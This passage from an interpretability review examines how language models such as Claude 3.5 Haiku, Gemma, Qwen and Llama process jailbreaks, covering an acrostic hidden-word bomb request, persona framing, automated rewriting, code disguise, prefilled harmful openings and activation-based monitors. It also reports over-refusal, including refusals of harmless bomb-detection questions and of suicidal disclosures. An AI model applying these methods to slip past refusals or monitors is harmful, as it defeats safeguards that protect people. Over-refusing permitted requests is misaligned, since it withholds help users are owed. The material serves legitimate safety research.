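They found that features for detecting harm interacted with a refusal feature to reduce the model's attention to the correct answer. Weakening that one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. In this case, a harm signal altered the answer by changing where attention moved information. Swain and Dutta's measure of suppression strength would miss this effect, because it counts only direct connections between features and not changes in attention.

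## A traced request in Claude 3.5 Haiku that was recognised too late

The best-known trace of a jailbreak inside a commercial model is Lindsey and colleagues' trace of one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt hides the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words, then asks the model to decode the word and explain how to make a bomb. It doesn't involve fiction or role-play. The model wrote the word, gave about a sentence of dangerous information, and then said it could not provide detailed instructions.

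This case is evidence about late recognition, because the model began to comply and then stopped partway through its answer. It can't show whether harm features stay active when a request appears inside a story, because the harmful word was hidden.

### How the model refuses the plain request

For comparison, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model directly how to make a bomb and traced its refusal back from the first word, "I". The word "bomb" activates features for bombs and other weapons. Together with the word "make", these activate features for making a bomb, which activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. Those activate the harmful-request features, which lead to refusal, as they did for the cleaning products.

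The combination of "bomb" and "make" matters because people ask about bombs for many harmless reasons, such as an interest in history. A model that refused whenever bombs came up would refuse far too often.

### Assembling the word letter by letter

The attribution graph suggests that the model had not worked out the word "BOMB" before writing it at the start of its answer to the concealed request. Features for each of the four source words combine with features for taking initials, and each combination promotes outputs with a particular letter in a particular position. These steps run in parallel, and the graph shows no point where their results combine into the idea of a bomb.

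Separate letters can still produce the right word, because the model gives every possible next token a score and each letter's contribution adds to it. If each correct letter adds 2 to a token's score, "BOMB" scores 8 and a token with only three correct letters scores 6. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so "BOMB" is $e^{8-6} \approx 7.4$ times as likely as the other token, even though nothing in the model represents the word as a whole.

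The model's mistakes fit this account. It almost always got the first three letters right, but it had roughly a 10% chance of writing something like "BOMH" or "BOMBO". A model that had retrieved the word "bomb" would be unlikely to misspell it. Lindsey and colleagues also noticed that one group of features for the letter B did not positively support the final word, which may explain why the errors come at the end.

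It is harder to establish that the model had no internal representation of the word "bomb". Claude 3.5 Haiku can represent a word before writing it. In its rhyming couplets, features for the last word of a line are often active before the line begins. But Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, and they could not tell whether the model had not planned the rest or the transcoder had missed the plan. The transcoder could also have missed an early representation of "bomb", although the misspellings make that less likely.

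### Why writing the word was not enough

After writing the word, the model had nothing left to decode, but it still didn't refuse. It then restated the request, and the graphs for those tokens show mainly copying, simple pattern completion and grammar, with no strong path towards refusal.

The graphs show only active features, so they couldn't explain why the refusal features had stayed inactive. Lindsey and colleagues therefore searched the activations for features that seemed related to harm or refusal. The table compares these features' activations with those on the plain request.

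| Position | What the feature seems to respond to | Activation, as a share of its level on the plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Label that opens the assistant's turn | Often refusal, but not specifically | 30% |
| The same label, and the line breaks before it | Harmful requests or refusals (one feature at each position) | About 2% |
| The decoded word | Possibly harmful requests or refusals (first candidate) | About 30% |
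| The decoded word | Possibly harmful requests or refusals (second candidate) | About 10% |

Another feature was active on the part of the prompt about how to make the object. It activates most strongly on passages about making weapons, and less strongly on passages about making other things.

The usual harm signal was therefore present at the decoded word, but it was much weaker than on the plain request. The comparison is imperfect because the word appears here in capitals in the model's own answer, rather than in the user's message. Harmful-request features respond mostly to improper requests from a human, so the change of speaker could account for some of the gap. It can't have made activation impossible, because Lindsey and colleagues were able to activate the features at that same token.

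### Connecting the object with the request to make it

Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the model had the information it needed but hadn't combined it. Features for bombs and for a request for instructions were both active at the decoded word, but attention, which would have had to bring them together, apparently did not. Features for making a bomb became active only after the model restated the request in its own words. The two features that had been active on the plain request then reached roughly 80% of their level on that request.

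To test this explanation, the researchers activated one of these "making" features at the decoded word. This also activated the harmful-request features, and the model could refuse immediately. They also tried features that respond to the word "bomb" in more general contexts. These raised the probability of refusing from almost nothing to 6% at most, and no strength they tried made refusal the most likely outcome, although the model sometimes began to refuse before the next sentence.

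The contrast between the two edits is good evidence that the model was missing the connection and did not just need a stronger signal about bombs. But the successful edit set the "making" feature to ten times the level it later reached without intervention. A very strong signal of this kind can therefore produce a refusal, but the normal amount might not have been enough. When the feature became active naturally a few words later, the model had only about a 5% chance of starting to refuse, though by then it was also in the middle of a sentence.

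Open models show a looser parallel. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests phrased as commands and rewrote them in seven other grammatical forms. They gave each version to each of 16 models ten times and measured the share of requests that got a harmful answer at least once. In every model, at least one new form raised this share, and the largest rise per model was between 15 and 71 percentage points.

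The models could apparently still detect the harm. Klerings and colleagues trained a classifier only on activations from commands, and it separated harmful from harmless prompts about as well in the other forms, with an accuracy of around 70%. Guessing would give 50%, so this is not a strong signal, but the harmless prompts had been chosen because they looked harmful, which made the two harder to tell apart.

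In Gemma 2 2B, Klerings and colleagues then amplified an early feature that responds to commands. The model went back to refusing every harmful request that it had answered in one of the other forms. Amplifying random features at the same strength restored refusal for only 18% of these requests on average. Amplifying the command feature also made the model refuse 49% to 66% of the harmless prompts it had answered, depending on their form. They conclude that refusal depends on both harmful content and the grammar of a command.

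Claude 3.5 Haiku was missing what the user wanted to do with the object, which is part of the request's meaning and not just its grammar. Still, both results suggest that a model can represent a harmful subject but not refuse, because the evidence that someone is asking for harmful help is too weak. Fiction might also weaken that evidence, since characters can discuss a weapon without the user directly asking how to make one, but neither study tested this.

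### Grammar and consistency against refusal

Lindsey and colleagues also looked at how likely the model was to refuse at successive points in its answer.

| Point in the answer | Likelihood of turning to refusal |
|---|---|
| Just after the decoded word | Negligible |
| After the model restates the request | About 5% |
| One word later | About 30% |
| After the model names a first ingredient | Very low until the clause or sentence ends |
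| At the start of the next sentence | The model begins to refuse |

A refusal is less likely just after the model has named an ingredient than it was one word earlier, even though the text has become more obviously dangerous. Recognition of harm alone can't easily explain this drop. Lindsey and colleagues attribute it to two competing tendencies, one to refuse the request and the other to finish the explanation grammatically and consistently.

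Just before the first ingredient, the model can still avoid naming it by referring vaguely to certain materials and adding that it won't describe them, which it did in about 30% of continuations. After a specific ingredient, the natural continuation is a list. Lindsey and colleagues examined every plausible alternative token at each of the following positions and found that the model was very likely to continue the list until it reached the end of the sentence or a break between clauses.

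Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, makes the stronger claim that the model recognised the dangerous request "well before" it could steer the conversation back. The gap was less than a sentence, and the clearest internal evidence at the start of that sentence comes from the features for making a bomb. Those features identify the task but don't show that the model judged it harmful. However, the 5% chance of refusing suggests that information about harm was already having some effect.

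The delay does not occur with every concealed request, even in this model. With slight variations of the prompt, such as a different source word with the same first letter, the model was very likely to refuse as soon as it had restated the request. Chen and Lindsey (2025) later traced a variant in which spelling out the word triggered a refusal.

### The turn to refusal at a new sentence

After finishing its first full sentence, the model began the next one with "However" and declined to go into detail. In the graph for that word, harmful-request features combine with features that respond to the start of a new sentence. The harmful-request features get part of their input from bomb-making features. These are active on the model's own restatement of the request, which spelled out the connection the model had failed to make when it read the prompt.

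A second group of refusal features competes with the first by suppressing "However" and promoting "I", the start of a direct refusal.

Lindsey and colleagues tested what the new-sentence features do by setting them to zero in two ways. In one version they froze the attention patterns, so the edit could change what information the attention heads moved but not which positions they took it from. In the other they let the patterns change. The table also includes the earlier edit at the decoded word, which also depended on attention.

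| Edit | Attention patterns frozen | Attention patterns free |
|---|---|---|
| Set the new-sentence features to zero | Mostly refuses directly, without "However" | Continues to comply |
| Activate a "making" feature at the decoded word | Does not refuse | Can refuse immediately |

When attention is free to change, removing the new-sentence features prevents the refusal, so they must help to cause it by influencing where the model attends. Perhaps they cause attention heads to attend to the earlier dangerous text when a sentence ends. The graph can't confirm this, because it takes the attention patterns as given. It suggests that the features affect only the wording of the refusal, and the researchers might have concluded the same if they had run only the version with attention frozen.

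The second row also supports this. Adding the missing information about the task produced a refusal only when it could also change where the heads attended. So both the failure to refuse at the decoded word and the later recovery depend on where the heads attend, which the graphs don't explain.

### Sentence boundaries in other models

In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) tested more broadly whether models delay refusing until a sentence ends. They compared complete and grammatically unfinished versions of 210 harmful questions in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The models gave harmful answers more often to the unfinished versions. When they refused, they mostly did so after the sentence had ended.

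Some of this is because a refusal is normally a separate sentence, so it first fits after the current sentence ends. The timing alone doesn't show whether the model had registered the harm earlier. The set-up also differs from the Claude 3.5 Haiku case, where the model was finishing a sentence it had started itself.

Kim and colleagues have better evidence from an intervention. In Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, they identified neurons whose activity rose at the ends of sentences and multiplied their activations. Doubling them led to more immediate refusals and fewer harmful answers, but quadrupling them reduced refusals again and produced unrelated text. Processing at the end of a sentence seems to help start a refusal in these models, at least when the edit is moderate.

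Kim and colleagues also found that the models gave harmful answers less often when the unfinished part marked the question as hypothetical than when the question was complete. They suggest that this wording makes the request look more like a scenario than an instruction. The result counts against the idea that labelling something hypothetical is enough to stop a model from refusing. However, it applies to a brief cue attached to a single question, and a developed hypothetical scenario may have a very different effect.

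### What attribution graphs leave out

The account of the hidden word depends heavily on attribution graphs, which describe a substitute for the model rather than the model itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that researchers judge such a substitute by whether its outputs match the original's. A substitute could pass this test while using a different mechanism, so a feature in the graph may not correspond to anything in the original model.

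Without correction, the substitute model often predicts a different next token from the original. When researchers graph a single prompt, they correct the substitute's errors on that prompt. The correction guarantees that the two models give the same answer, so their agreement is not evidence that the original uses the mechanism shown in the graph.

Interventions are more convincing because researchers make them in the original model. Some of their agreement with the graph is still automatic, because the procedure holds features at chosen values up to a certain layer, which guarantees the predicted direct effects before that layer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in what the model writes. The immediate refusal after the edit at the decoded word is evidence of this kind, and it is stronger than the graphs' account of how the model combines the letters.

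The corrections, shown in the graph as error nodes, can also hide the most important part of the computation. In a graph of another disguised request, for malicious software, nearly all the nodes over the disguised words were error nodes. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused that request, but the graph could not show what had activated its refusal features. Transcoders are less accurate on unusual text, so error nodes are likely to hide more of the computation for concealed requests than for ordinary ones.

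Transcoders may also misrepresent how a model encodes information. In their Neuronpedia survey, Lindsey and colleagues describe how transcoders can split a continuous structure into many separate features. For example, other researchers have found evidence that models place numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry, but attribution graphs of addition show features for particular combinations of numbers. If a model represents harm by degrees, as researchers assume when they measure it along a single direction, a transcoder might split that scale into many narrow features. Activations of 30% and 10% in two of those features would then be a poor guide to the strength of the whole signal.

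The missing explanation of attention is probably the most serious gap in this case. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, have since developed a way to fill it. An attention head gives each pair of positions a score, which helps determine how much information it moves from one to the other. If $x_q$ is the activation at the position that receives information and $x_k$ is the activation at a position it could come from, the score is

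$$s(q,k) = x_q^\top W x_k \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i \, b_j \, (f_i^\top W g_j)$$

where $W$ is fixed for each head. The features active at the first position have directions $f_i$ and activations $a_i$, and those at the second have directions $g_j$ and activations $b_j$. The sum omits constant terms and whatever the features fail to capture. Each remaining term gives the contribution of one pair of features, so researchers can see which pairs made a head attend to a particular position.

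When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question, for example, the original graph showed only that the model had copied the letter of the right option. The new method showed that the attention heads attended to that option because features there marked it as correct. When Kamath and colleagues reduced those features on the right option and added them to a wrong one, the model's answer changed.

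Their worked examples do not include the hidden word, so the proposed failure of attention at the decoded word is still a hypothesis. It would also be difficult to test with the new method, because a head divides a fixed amount of attention among positions, and the method does not automatically identify what kept the head from attending to a given one. Researchers would need to know why the heads at the decoded word failed to combine the object and the request.

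Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as "existence proofs". This one shows that a model can begin a harmful answer with little sign of the usual harm signal, then refuse once its own words have made the request explicit. The case can't be used to estimate how often that happens, partly because they chose it from among the prompts on which their method worked.

This 2024 model also answered without writing out any reasoning first. A model that reasons in writing could decode the word and restate the request before answering, giving it an earlier chance to connect the two.

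Extending this work to fiction would take much more effort. According to Anthropic, understanding the graph for a prompt of tens of words took a few hours. A prompt that places a request inside a story can be many times longer, and researchers would need to trace the text around the request in particular.

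## Other traced requests: a refusal set off by spelling, and framed requests in open models

To help explain the hidden-word case, Chen and Lindsey looked for a similar prompt that Claude 3.5 Haiku would refuse. They spelled out "bomb" with spaces between the letters and asked how to make one. They expected the model to still refuse, but less readily than it refused the plain request. Instead, it refused more readily, apparently for a different reason.

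### A refusal that does not depend on the task

In the attribution graph for the refusal's first word, "I", the separate letters combine as expected to activate features for the word "bomb". These activate features for bombs and weapons, then harmful-request features and refusal. But Chen and Lindsey found no features specifically for making a bomb, which had been central to the earlier traces. The word "make" weakly promoted one early harmful-request feature, but most of the influence came directly from the features for "bomb".

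If the verb matters so little, changing it should make little difference. The researchers changed the request to a harmless one about detecting a bomb, and the model still refused. It replied that it does not give advice about creating explosives or weapons, although the request was not about creating them. It gave the same reply to a question about detecting a bomb in which only the spelling of "bomb" was unusual, and added advice for people who have thoughts of violence.

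| How the word appears | Request to make a bomb | Request to detect a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Written normally | Refuses | Answers |
| Hidden in first letters | Starts to comply, then refuses | Answers |
| Spelled out with spaces | Refuses | Refuses |

### Why the refusal described the wrong request

Chen and Lindsey traced the word "creating" in the refusal of the detection request. The graph suggests the model combined the concept of a bomb with a tendency to name something it would refuse. Once it had written that it does not provide advice, grammar and consistency favoured naming a harmful topic, and making bombs is an obvious one. In the hidden-word case, similar pressure had kept the model complying until the end of a sentence.

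They tested this with two interventions. When they set the features for saying "bomb" to −10 times their normal activation, the features for saying "making" fell to 1% of their original level. The model then declined to advise on identifying or detecting particular people or groups, which it normally refuses to do but is unrelated to bombs. When they did the same to the group of features for an assistant refusing, the features for saying "making" became inactive, and the sentence ended with "bomb detection", which the user had asked about.

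Both edited sentences mention detection, so the model seems to have had information about the real task while it was writing the false description. It probably registered the verb, but the verb had less influence on the sentence than the refusal already under way. These edits explain only how the refusal continued, not why the model had started to refuse several words earlier.

### A cause hidden in error nodes

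One feature for "bomb" promotes several harmful-request features, but it can't be enough to cause the refusal, because it was more active on a normally spelled question about detecting a bomb, which the model answers. When Chen and Lindsey traced the early harmful-request features further back, they mostly reached error nodes, so the graph doesn't show the cause.

They speculate that the spelled-out word resembles jailbreaks the model learned to refuse in training. A feature for obscured text that fed into the harmful-request features would have supported this, but they found none. If they are right, the model was responding to apparent disguise rather than to any harm in the task.

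### Feature labels based on narrow examples

The finding that the graph has no bomb-making features depends on the features' labels. Some features in the published graph appear to be about making bombs, judging by the example texts displayed with them. Chen and Lindsey labelled the features using a different, internal collection of texts. They found the displayed examples misleading because the public dataset they came from was too narrow.

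To demonstrate this, they wrote more varied prompts and compared each feature's activation with its highest level in the displayed examples. One feature reached 89% of that level on a question about how to make a bomb. It also reached 115% on a username containing "bomb", 114% on a question about the word's meaning in slang, and 90% on a line of code that used the word as a name, so it evidently responds to the word in many settings.

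A harmful-request feature was harder to test because none of the short prompts tried activated it as strongly as the top displayed examples. It reached 79% of their level on a question about making a bomb, 78% on one about what a notorious manual contains, and 68% on one about making a chemical weapon. It therefore responds to a wider range of prompts than the displayed examples suggest.

The wrong labels would have led to the opposite conclusion, that the model refused because it recognised a request to make a bomb. Anyone who drew that conclusion from the displayed examples would have had little reason to try the harmless version.

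### Harm features without understanding, and compliance with harm detected

The example of the spelled-out word shows that harmful-request features can lead to a refusal that hardly depends on what the user wants to do. Active harm features therefore don't prove that a model has understood a request. A researcher who finds them on a framed request still needs to check whether they respond to the request itself, an alarming word or the framing.

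Open models have a similar problem when people disclose suicidal thoughts. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) computed a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, leaving out any about suicide or self-harm. The direction still predicted and contributed to refusals of these disclosures, though the people writing them were mostly expressing distress rather than asking for harmful help. Phi-4-mini, the model that refused most often, declined or failed to engage with 21% to 28% of disclosures, depending on the dataset.

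Removing the direction made models engage more, but it didn't reliably make their answers safer and sometimes made them worse. Preventing a mistaken refusal was therefore not enough to ensure a good answer. By contrast, a response protocol developed with clinicians reduced both refusals and the risks in the answers.

A model can also detect harm and still answer. In the two-choice questions with a stated harmful purpose, Claude 3.5 Haiku often chose the wrong option, but Goel, Gurnee and colleagues found that a feature marking correct answers was more active over the correct option in 93% of cases. The model had registered the harm strongly enough to change its answer, even though it appeared to comply.

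### Framed requests in small open models

Outside researchers can't trace Claude because they don't have access to its internal activations. But Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that anyone can use to make attribution graphs for popular open models. Some of the few public graphs of framed requests come from the research blog of Zenity, a company that works on the security of AI agents.

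Zenity Labs' *Interpreting Jailbreaks and Prompt Injections with Attribution Graphs* includes a conversation with Gemma 2 2B. The user asks for an email that would trick someone into giving up a password, the assistant refuses, and the user then tells it to disregard the law, danger and honesty. The researcher wrote the refusal as part of the prompt. The model complied with the final request, and the attribution graph contained features related to cybersecurity and illegal activity.

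The model seems to register harm but comply anyway. Zenity Labs did not edit any of those features, so the graph doesn't show whether they affected the answer. They may reflect the mentions of legality in the earlier refusal and the user's second message rather than a judgment about the request. Comparing this request with a harmless one in the same conversation would help to separate these explanations. The post suggests using such features to monitor conversations, which could work even if they don't affect the answer, provided they don't appear too often in harmless conversations.

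Zenity Labs' *Appendix* traces how Qwen3 1.7B responds to a request for software to overwhelm a website with traffic. After a refusal, the user claimed that the attack was a permitted test on their own server, and the model partly complied, with many disclaimers. The strongest interpretable influence on the first word of this reply, "I", was a feature that promotes that word. Multiplying the feature's activation by −3 made the model comply more fully.

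Zenity Labs traced the influences on this feature back to the word "I" in the earlier refusal. These influences passed through a "bridge" feature that the researcher couldn't interpret. Doubling the bridge feature produced a firm refusal, while slightly amplifying the features on the earlier "I" only added disclaimers. Error nodes also fed strongly into the bridge feature, so the interpretable features may have been only a small part of its input.

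The post cautions that the bridge feature may merely correlate with the real path through those error nodes. By a standard measure of such graphs, only 28% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the input through features, and the rest came from error nodes. The experiment shows that an earlier refusal in the conversation can affect a later one, but it doesn't test whether the model still registered the attack as harmful or whether the claim of permission changed that.

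The same appendix does test a feature group labelled "safety / permission", but on a request with no story, role or claim of permission. Qwen3 1.7B refused to write a deceptive email until Zenity Labs multiplied the group's activations by −3. Reversing a feature labelled "regret" also made the model comply. Two other features had this effect only when reversed together, which fits Swain and Dutta's view that refusal depends on several features at once. These edits suggest which features supported refusal of the unframed request, but they don't show what happens to those features when a framing is added.

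A third graph, of Qwen3 4B, covers a question about the events in Tiananmen Square, placed inside a document that imitates a system instruction. Features related to regret and to unethical or illegal acts were active, and tripling the regret features turned a partial refusal into a complete one. A question about history is not a request for harmful help, and Zenity Labs describes the topic as sensitive for a model developed in China. Despite their labels, these features may therefore reflect what the model has learned to avoid more than any harm it has recognised.

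### Graphs of attacks on Llama 2

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, compared attribution graphs for 30 pairs of prompts in Llama 2 7B. The model refused all three prompts with named personas, all four with special modes, all four with hypothetical or educational framings, and one that mentioned a film about hacking. Because none of these framings worked, the paper seems to address the question less directly than its choice of attacks suggests.

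Only four attacks counted as successful, and at least three of them moved from a harmless topic to a harmful one without any role or story. Even these may not be clear cases of compliance. The first ten tokens of one answer were a stock opening about being a responsible AI model, though Wagle and colleagues report that longer versions went on to technical content. The paper therefore has no graph of a refusal reversal caused by fiction, role-play or a hypothetical.

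It also lacks the comparison needed to measure one. Each attack is paired with a benign prompt, such as a request to explain photosynthesis, rather than with the same harmful request without the framing. The differences between the two graphs therefore reflect topic, harm and framing together.

Wagle and colleagues' "safety suppression" measure counts any feature whose activation fell by more than half, without identifying which features relate to safety. They suggest that the features suppressed in one failed attack, on a request for a cake recipe, were involved in writing recipes. The measure did not correlate significantly with attack success. They take this as a sign that successful attacks bypass safety features while leaving them active, but a count of unlabelled features can't support that conclusion.

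Their main positive result concerns what they call path rerouting. They measured how much the strength of each of the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph changed under attack. The average change correlated with attack success at 0.46 when the graphs covered the first six layers. With 16 layers, the correlation fell to 0.21 and was no longer statistically significant.

They blame poor transcoders in the added layers, but the original six layers had the same problem. The transcoders for two of them explained only 21% and 44% of the variation in the outputs they were supposed to reproduce. The graphs also connect features only at the same token position, so they can't show how attention moves information about harm from the request to the start of the answer, where the loss was largest in the controlled role-play tests.

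Wagle and colleagues tried to restore refusal by zeroing the three features that had increased most under each successful attack. This failed in all four cases, but those features accounted for only about 15% of the newly emerged activation, so the failure is weak evidence about how the attacks worked.

A separate plot of the model's activations is more relevant to whether the model registers harm. At layer 5, successful jailbreaks lie between the harmful and harmless requests, but by layer 15 they lie among the harmful ones. Wagle and colleagues interpret this as the attacks steering the model into an unsafe state. It could equally mean that the model increasingly represents these requests as harmful but answers them anyway. The plot reduces thousands of activations to two dimensions and doesn't separate the jailbreaks by type, so it can't show which interpretation is right for fiction or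 role-play.

### The nearest trace of role-play in Claude

Anthropic does not appear to have published an attribution graph of a Claude model answering a harmful request framed as fiction, role-play or a hypothetical. Its closest trace is of a harmless question asked in role-play, in which Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, told Claude 3.5 Haiku to be a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model replied that it didn't know, although it answered correctly without a persona or when told to be a graduate student.

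In the graph, the preschool persona activates features for young children and for an assistant playing a child, and these promote "I don't know". A feature for difficult problems also contributes, but it was active with the graduate persona too, so it wasn't enough on its own to prevent an answer. The feature was inactive when the preschool persona was asked about the square root of 25, which it answered. Amplifying the feature there made the model more likely to decline.

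Kauvar also tripled one of the child features without giving the model a persona. When asked its age, the model said it was five years old instead of explaining that it was an AI. Role-play features can therefore change the model's answer, including whether it withholds information it would otherwise give. The persona in this case made the model decline a question it could answer. Nobody has tested whether personas that make it answer harmful requests work through similar features.

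## Measuring harm while the answer is being written

Most of the measurements so far end at the assistant-start tokens, before the answer begins. As the model writes, it also processes its own text, which may state the harm more plainly than the request did. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed course partway through its answer in roughly this way. Researchers have therefore looked for harm signals at the tokens of the answer, partly to see whether a model that did not register the harm in a framed request registers it later.

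### How far into an answer safety training reaches

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with the pretrained models they were built from, token by token, on harmful answers. The models' predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. On a set of 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its replies with one of two stock refusal phrases. Making the pretrained version begin with a similar phrase cut its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to as low as 2.1%. Safety training can apparently get most of its effect by changing how a model begins its reply.

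As Qi and colleagues supplied more of the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models went from almost never giving harmful answers to giving them more than half the time. People who write training examples have little reason to write a refusal that starts partway through a harmful answer. A model that has learned to refuse at once also rarely produces a harmful opening in training, so training hardly ever penalises it for continuing one.

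Newer models still have this problem. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of a harmful answer. But how far into an answer safety training remains effective depends on how the training is done. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly safety training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Training in stages raised the average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0.

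All of this concerns what a model is likely to write, but a model could represent the harm in its answer without that changing its next word. *JailbreakLens* (2024), an early attempt to examine a model's activations while it answers, includes a successful jailbreak prompt that nested the request in layers of fiction. The model's activations resembled those for a safe prompt. This is one of the few internal measurements of fiction in the ordinary sense, but it is a single example.

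### Two directions in the prompt and two in the answer

In *HARC*, Chua and colleagues measured harm and refusal both in the prompt and during the answer. For the prompt they used the same two token positions as Zhao, Huang and colleagues. For the answer they averaged the activations over its first 32 tokens and compared three sorts of reply: benign answers, harmful answers and refusals. Since the models refuse plainly harmful requests, the researchers obtained the harmful answers by removing the refusal direction. The two answer directions, before scaling to length one, are

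$$v_{\text{harm}} = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{benign}}, \qquad v_{\text{refusal}} = \bar{h}_{\text{refusal}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}}$$

where each $\bar{h}$ is the average activation for that sort of reply. With the two prompt directions, that makes four.

The refusal direction comes from comparing two kinds of reply to harmful requests, so the content of the requests should largely cancel out. It may not cancel out in the harm direction, which comes from comparing harmful and benign answers to different requests.

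In Llama 3.1 8B, the four directions overlap heavily at layer 12 but are much more distinct at layer 27, where the two answer directions, harm and refusal, have a cosine of 0.27. In Qwen2.5 7B, their cosine at layer 27 is 0.69, so the two directions come close to measuring the same thing during the answer.

Given these cosines, a harmful answer can show a raised "refusal signal" and still score well below an actual refusal. The refusal direction points from harmful answers to refusals, so harmful answers must on average score lower on it than refusals. The positive cosine means that they also score higher than benign answers on average. If benign answers averaged 0 and refusals 3, for example, harmful answers might average 1.

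### Persona framing, rewriting and code disguise

Chua and colleagues then measured successful examples of three attacks. The first gives the model an unrestricted persona. The second is PAIR, the automated rewriting method that Swain and Dutta also used. The third disguises the request as code, so it is closer to a concealed request than a framed one. The table shows the results at layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B.

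| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | During the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | Kept | Lowered | Both signals strong |
| Rewriting | Lowered, to below the benign level | Raised | Both signals strong |
| Code disguise | Lowered, close to benign | Lowered, close to benign | Both signals weaker, but distinct from benign |

The persona result agrees with the controlled role-play tests, in which the contrast between harmful and benign requests mostly persisted through the text of the request but shrank before the answer began. Rewriting seems to work differently, because the harm signal is missing when the model finishes reading the prompt, but its activations while writing resemble those for other harmful answers. This looks like late recognition, and it appears across many prompts rather than in one traced case.

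The pattern is less secure than the table suggests. The main plot shows each category's signal at the token where it peaks, which makes it easier to find a signal somewhere in the answer. A separate plot of averages across layers shows the refusal signal for code disguise as negative in Llama's late layers, including layer 27, although the main plot shows it above the benign level. The choice of token may explain the difference.

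Two passages about Qwen are also hard to reconcile. In one, the rewritten prompts have moderate to high levels of both signals, while in the other, rewriting pushes the harm signal below zero in both models. The Llama results are therefore better evidence that rewriting hides harm at the prompt stage.

### Why a higher refusal signal did not stop rewriting

If the refusal signal before the answer makes a model refuse, raising it should produce more refusals. Rewriting the requests raised this signal, yet the attacks still succeeded. Chua and colleagues argue that with both persona framing and rewriting, the refusal signal during the answer comes too late to change its course. This can't fully explain why rewriting works, because the signal had already risen before the first token. That early rise also conflicts with their general conclusion that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction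 while the model reads the prompt.

The rewritten request probably produced a higher signal than a benign prompt would, but not high enough to trigger refusal. This could happen if refusal needs some minimum level, as the role-play tests suggested.

The direction may also pick up something other than refusal. Chua and colleagues suggest that rewritten requests score lower on harm than benign prompts because the rewrites resemble educational or safety-minded text. Such cautious language might raise the refusal score, since the refusal direction comes from comparing blunt harmful requests with ordinary chat. Layer 27 was also chosen for the angles between the directions, not for its effect on what the model writes.

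The published comparison covers only successful rewritings. Comparing them with failed ones would help decide between these explanations. If the failed ones have higher refusal scores, it becomes more plausible that refusal requires a minimum score. If the scores are the same, the direction at that layer is probably a poor measure of the decision to refuse.

### Recognising harm or keeping track of the topic

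Chua and colleagues conclude that the model "knows what it is producing" but fails to turn that knowledge into a refusal, but their measurement supports a weaker claim. In their printed examples, the harmful answer is about making a bomb and the benign one recommends books on Roman history. A direction drawn between such answers will capture differences in subject, format and opening words as well as any judgement of harm. Even a model that didn't represent the request as wrong would have to represent that it was writing about explosives to produce a sensible next sentence.

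The model may be worse at recognising harm in code, which would explain why the signal is weaker when the answer is disguised as code. But the researchers built the direction from prose, so the signal could also be weaker because code looks less like that prose.

Research on prompts gives some reason to doubt that probes detect harm reliably. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious prompts relied heavily on trigger words and patterns of instruction, and that classifiers using only short sequences of words did about as well. *SafeSwitch* (2025) found that its probes for predicting unsafe answers often missed requests on subjects they did not treat as sensitive, such as promoting a religion.

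One way to test whether a signal reflects recognition of harm or only the topic would be to compare answers that share a subject and format but differ in harm. For instance, an explanation of how to commit a fraud could be paired with an equally detailed explanation of how investigators detect it. A signal that only follows the topic would be about the same for both.

The other comparison would keep the answer identical and change the request before it. The same passage would follow a student's ordinary question in one case and a stated plan to hurt someone in the other, so any difference in the harm measured over that passage would have to come from the request. This is the comparison that bears on whether the model registers that the request was wrong. *HARC* contains neither comparison. Even if changing the request made a difference, the cause could be alarming words in it, so it would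 be useful to also run a version of the reply-inversion test mid-answer.

A simpler check is to measure how well the visible text alone predicts the label. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) ran this check on probes that predict when a safety classifier is wrong. In all six comparisons, probes on internal activations caught more of the unsafe items the classifier had missed than word-sequence features did, by at least 21.6 percentage points. Activations can evidently hold information beyond the surface of the text, but the probes were tested on the classifier's mistakes rather than on harm in an answer.

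### Partial controls for topic

*AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a model's activations as it writes, and it comes nearest to the comparison that changes only the harm. At token $t$ its score is

$$g_t = f_t - \alpha c_t + \beta r_t$$

where $f_t$ forecasts whether harmful text is about to begin, $c_t$ measures evidence that the answer is safe or supportive, and $r_t$ measures how far the activations have moved from the prompt's in an unsafe direction. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weights. To learn $r_t$, the monitor trains on safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, so the topic of the request can't distinguish them.

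The table shows how well each version of the score worked on activations from Qwen3 8B. Each figure is the chance that the monitor ranks a randomly chosen harmful answer above a safe one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Parts of the score used | Unsafe dialogue | Harmful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of harm | 0.684 | 0.687 |
| Forecast and evidence of safety | 0.699 | 0.843 |
| All three | 0.714 | 0.858 |

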